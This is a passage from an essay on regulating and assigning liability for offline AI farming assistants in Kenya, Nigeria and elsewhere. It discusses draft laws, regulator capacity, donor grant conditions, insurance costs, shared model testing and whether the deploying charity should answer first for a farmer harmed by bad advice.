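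Nigeria's bill would give its information technology agency, NITDA, formal authority over algorithms. iAfrica reports that developers would have to register or get a licence, that high-risk systems would face annual audits, and that fines could reach 10 million naira or 2% of annual gross revenue. According to a 2026 ThisDay headline, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, the law was due in the summer. Rwanda has chosen to start with a policy and a Responsible AI Office. India's government issued guidelines that rely mainly on existing law. PRS India's *Standing Committee Report Summary* describes a parliamentary committee's review of AI regulation a few months later, in March 2026.

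Data-protection law would do little for Nafula in any of these countries, since nobody misused her personal data. An opinion piece, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), makes the same point about Nigeria's act, which governs what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it. If the charity began to collect conversations, the law would require it to justify collecting them, keep them secure and respect farmers' rights over them. A small charity may decide that this is too much work and keep no log, even though a log could help a farmer prove her case.

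### Can the regulators cope?

New duties achieve little if nobody checks compliance. Kenya's proposed AI Commissioner would have assessed risks across the economy, kept a public register, audited products, run testing programmes and investigated complaints. Latif calls the funding entirely inadequate because it depended on parliamentary allocations and donations. She contrasts it with the Central Bank of Kenya, which has an annual budget of billions of shillings but has still been slow to license loan apps.

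If 500 high-risk systems each need ten days of review a year, the regulator would need about 23 full-time reviewers, not counting the staff to handle complaints. Those reviewers would need to understand both language models and subjects such as medicine or crop science, and companies would pay them much more than the regulator would.

Existing regulators can sometimes act effectively. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined a digital lender, a restaurant and a school a total of about 9.4 million shillings. In 2024 Nigeria's FCCPC fined Meta $220 million over its handling of WhatsApp users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Both regulators had an identifiable company to pursue, and the penalties did not depend on showing what an AI model had told a particular person.

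Latif also warns that the bill never settled how the new commissioner would share work with regulators that already oversee banking, insurance and communications. For farming advice, the simplest solution may be to let the agriculture ministry judge the content and the consumer authority handle complaints. This would not require a new office, but both bodies would need some technical help.

### Contracts, grants and insurance

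Governments and donors can set many of the same duties without waiting for a law, because they pay for a lot of the projects. A donor could make its grant to Nafula's charity conditional on these terms:

- The charity distributes only a model file that has passed tests in Swahili, and it publishes the results.
- The start-up keeps every released version for at least three years.
- Farmers get a free complaint line and a card naming the organisation responsible.
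- The budget includes money to compensate people whom the assistant harms.

A ministry could put similar terms in its purchasing contracts. Latif recommends that public bodies also publish a register of the AI systems they use, modeled on Canada's rules for automated decisions. Grant and purchasing conditions work only while the money lasts, and a donor may stop checking when a project ends even though farmers still use the app. The donor should therefore hold back part of the grant to pay for a final update or a safe shutdown.

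Phone companies also have some influence. An operator that lets customers download an assistant without data charges could require signed updates and let users send complaints to its short code. It would have no control over copies shared on memory cards.

Insurance could pay farmers whom the start-up can't afford to compensate. Suppose 10,000 farmers each ask 100 questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a successful claim for 60,000 shillings. The insurer would expect ten claims a year, or 600,000 shillings. That is only 60 shillings a year per farmer, plus the insurer's costs and profit.

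This average doesn't show that many losses can occur together, because every phone runs the same model. If 500 farmers ask about the same weedkiller and follow the same wrong answer, the claims come to 30 million shillings in one season. Insurers dislike losses that arrive together, and they have little claims history to help them set a price. They would probably cap the total payment and require testing before they offered cover, and the testing would itself be useful.

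Testing would also cost each country less if several shared it. Brookings suggests that African researchers form networks and organisations with common standards for evaluating models, and that the African Union support shared research. At the pay rates in the TukaBench study, preparing 400 test requests in each of ten languages would cost $2,000, and grading 20 popular small models in all ten would cost $48,000. Five governments sharing these costs would pay $10,000 each, plus the cost of a small staff.

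Such a body couldn't fine anyone, but ministries and donors could refuse to buy models it hadn't tested. Developers might cooperate in return for expertise they lack, as Brookings hopes. The start-up would still have to test its finished app, because the shared tests wouldn't have caught an error the volunteers added later.

### Should the charity answer first?

Mobile money regulators made one licensed firm responsible for thousands of agents. A similar rule for offline AI would let Nafula claim against the charity, as the deployer, without first working out who caused the error. The charity could then try to recover the money from the start-up.

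The rule has several advantages. The charity has a local address, and Nafula knows its name. It also exposed her to the risk by choosing the app, its language and its users. If it expects to pay for harm caused by bad advice, it has a reason to ask for test results before it distributes anything.

But a mobile money provider earns a fee on many of its transactions and can see all of them in its ledger, while the charity earns nothing from the assistant and sees none of its conversations. The charity probably can't inspect the training data either, and the foreign company's licence prevents it from passing the cost of a claim on to that company. A claim for 30 million shillings could close the charity down, and some other charities would then stop offering assistants that help far more farmers than they harm.

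A limited version of the rule seems better than either extreme. The law could presume the deployer was at fault unless the deployer can show that it tested the exact file in the local language, trained its field workers and acted promptly on complaints. This would help with Nafula's missing log, because the charity would have to produce records of its own conduct without anyone needing to record hers. A deployer that had done all this would owe nothing unless Nafula could prove another failure.

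A cap on liability could protect small deployers from ruin, but the people they harm could recover less. If 500 farmers each lost 60,000 shillings and the law limited a charity's total payments to 5 million, each farmer would get 10,000. Donors could make up some of the difference by paying for insurance. Large deployers, such as ministries and phone companies, shouldn't need a cap.

The start-up should share the liability, because it knows the app better than the charity does and can fix it. The volunteers should generally be exempt if they publish their work for free and honestly describe what they tested. Without this exemption, few people would risk adapting a model to a language with few speakers, and some of those who did would publish anonymously.

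This rule does not help someone who gets the assistant outside the charity's programme. If Nafula's neighbour copies the unaltered app from her phone, he could still try to sue the start-up that signed it. If he loads an altered copy of the model into different software and nobody knows who altered it, he has no deployer to claim against. A court is unlikely to blame Nafula for sharing something she believed was helpful, so he would probably bear the loss himself.
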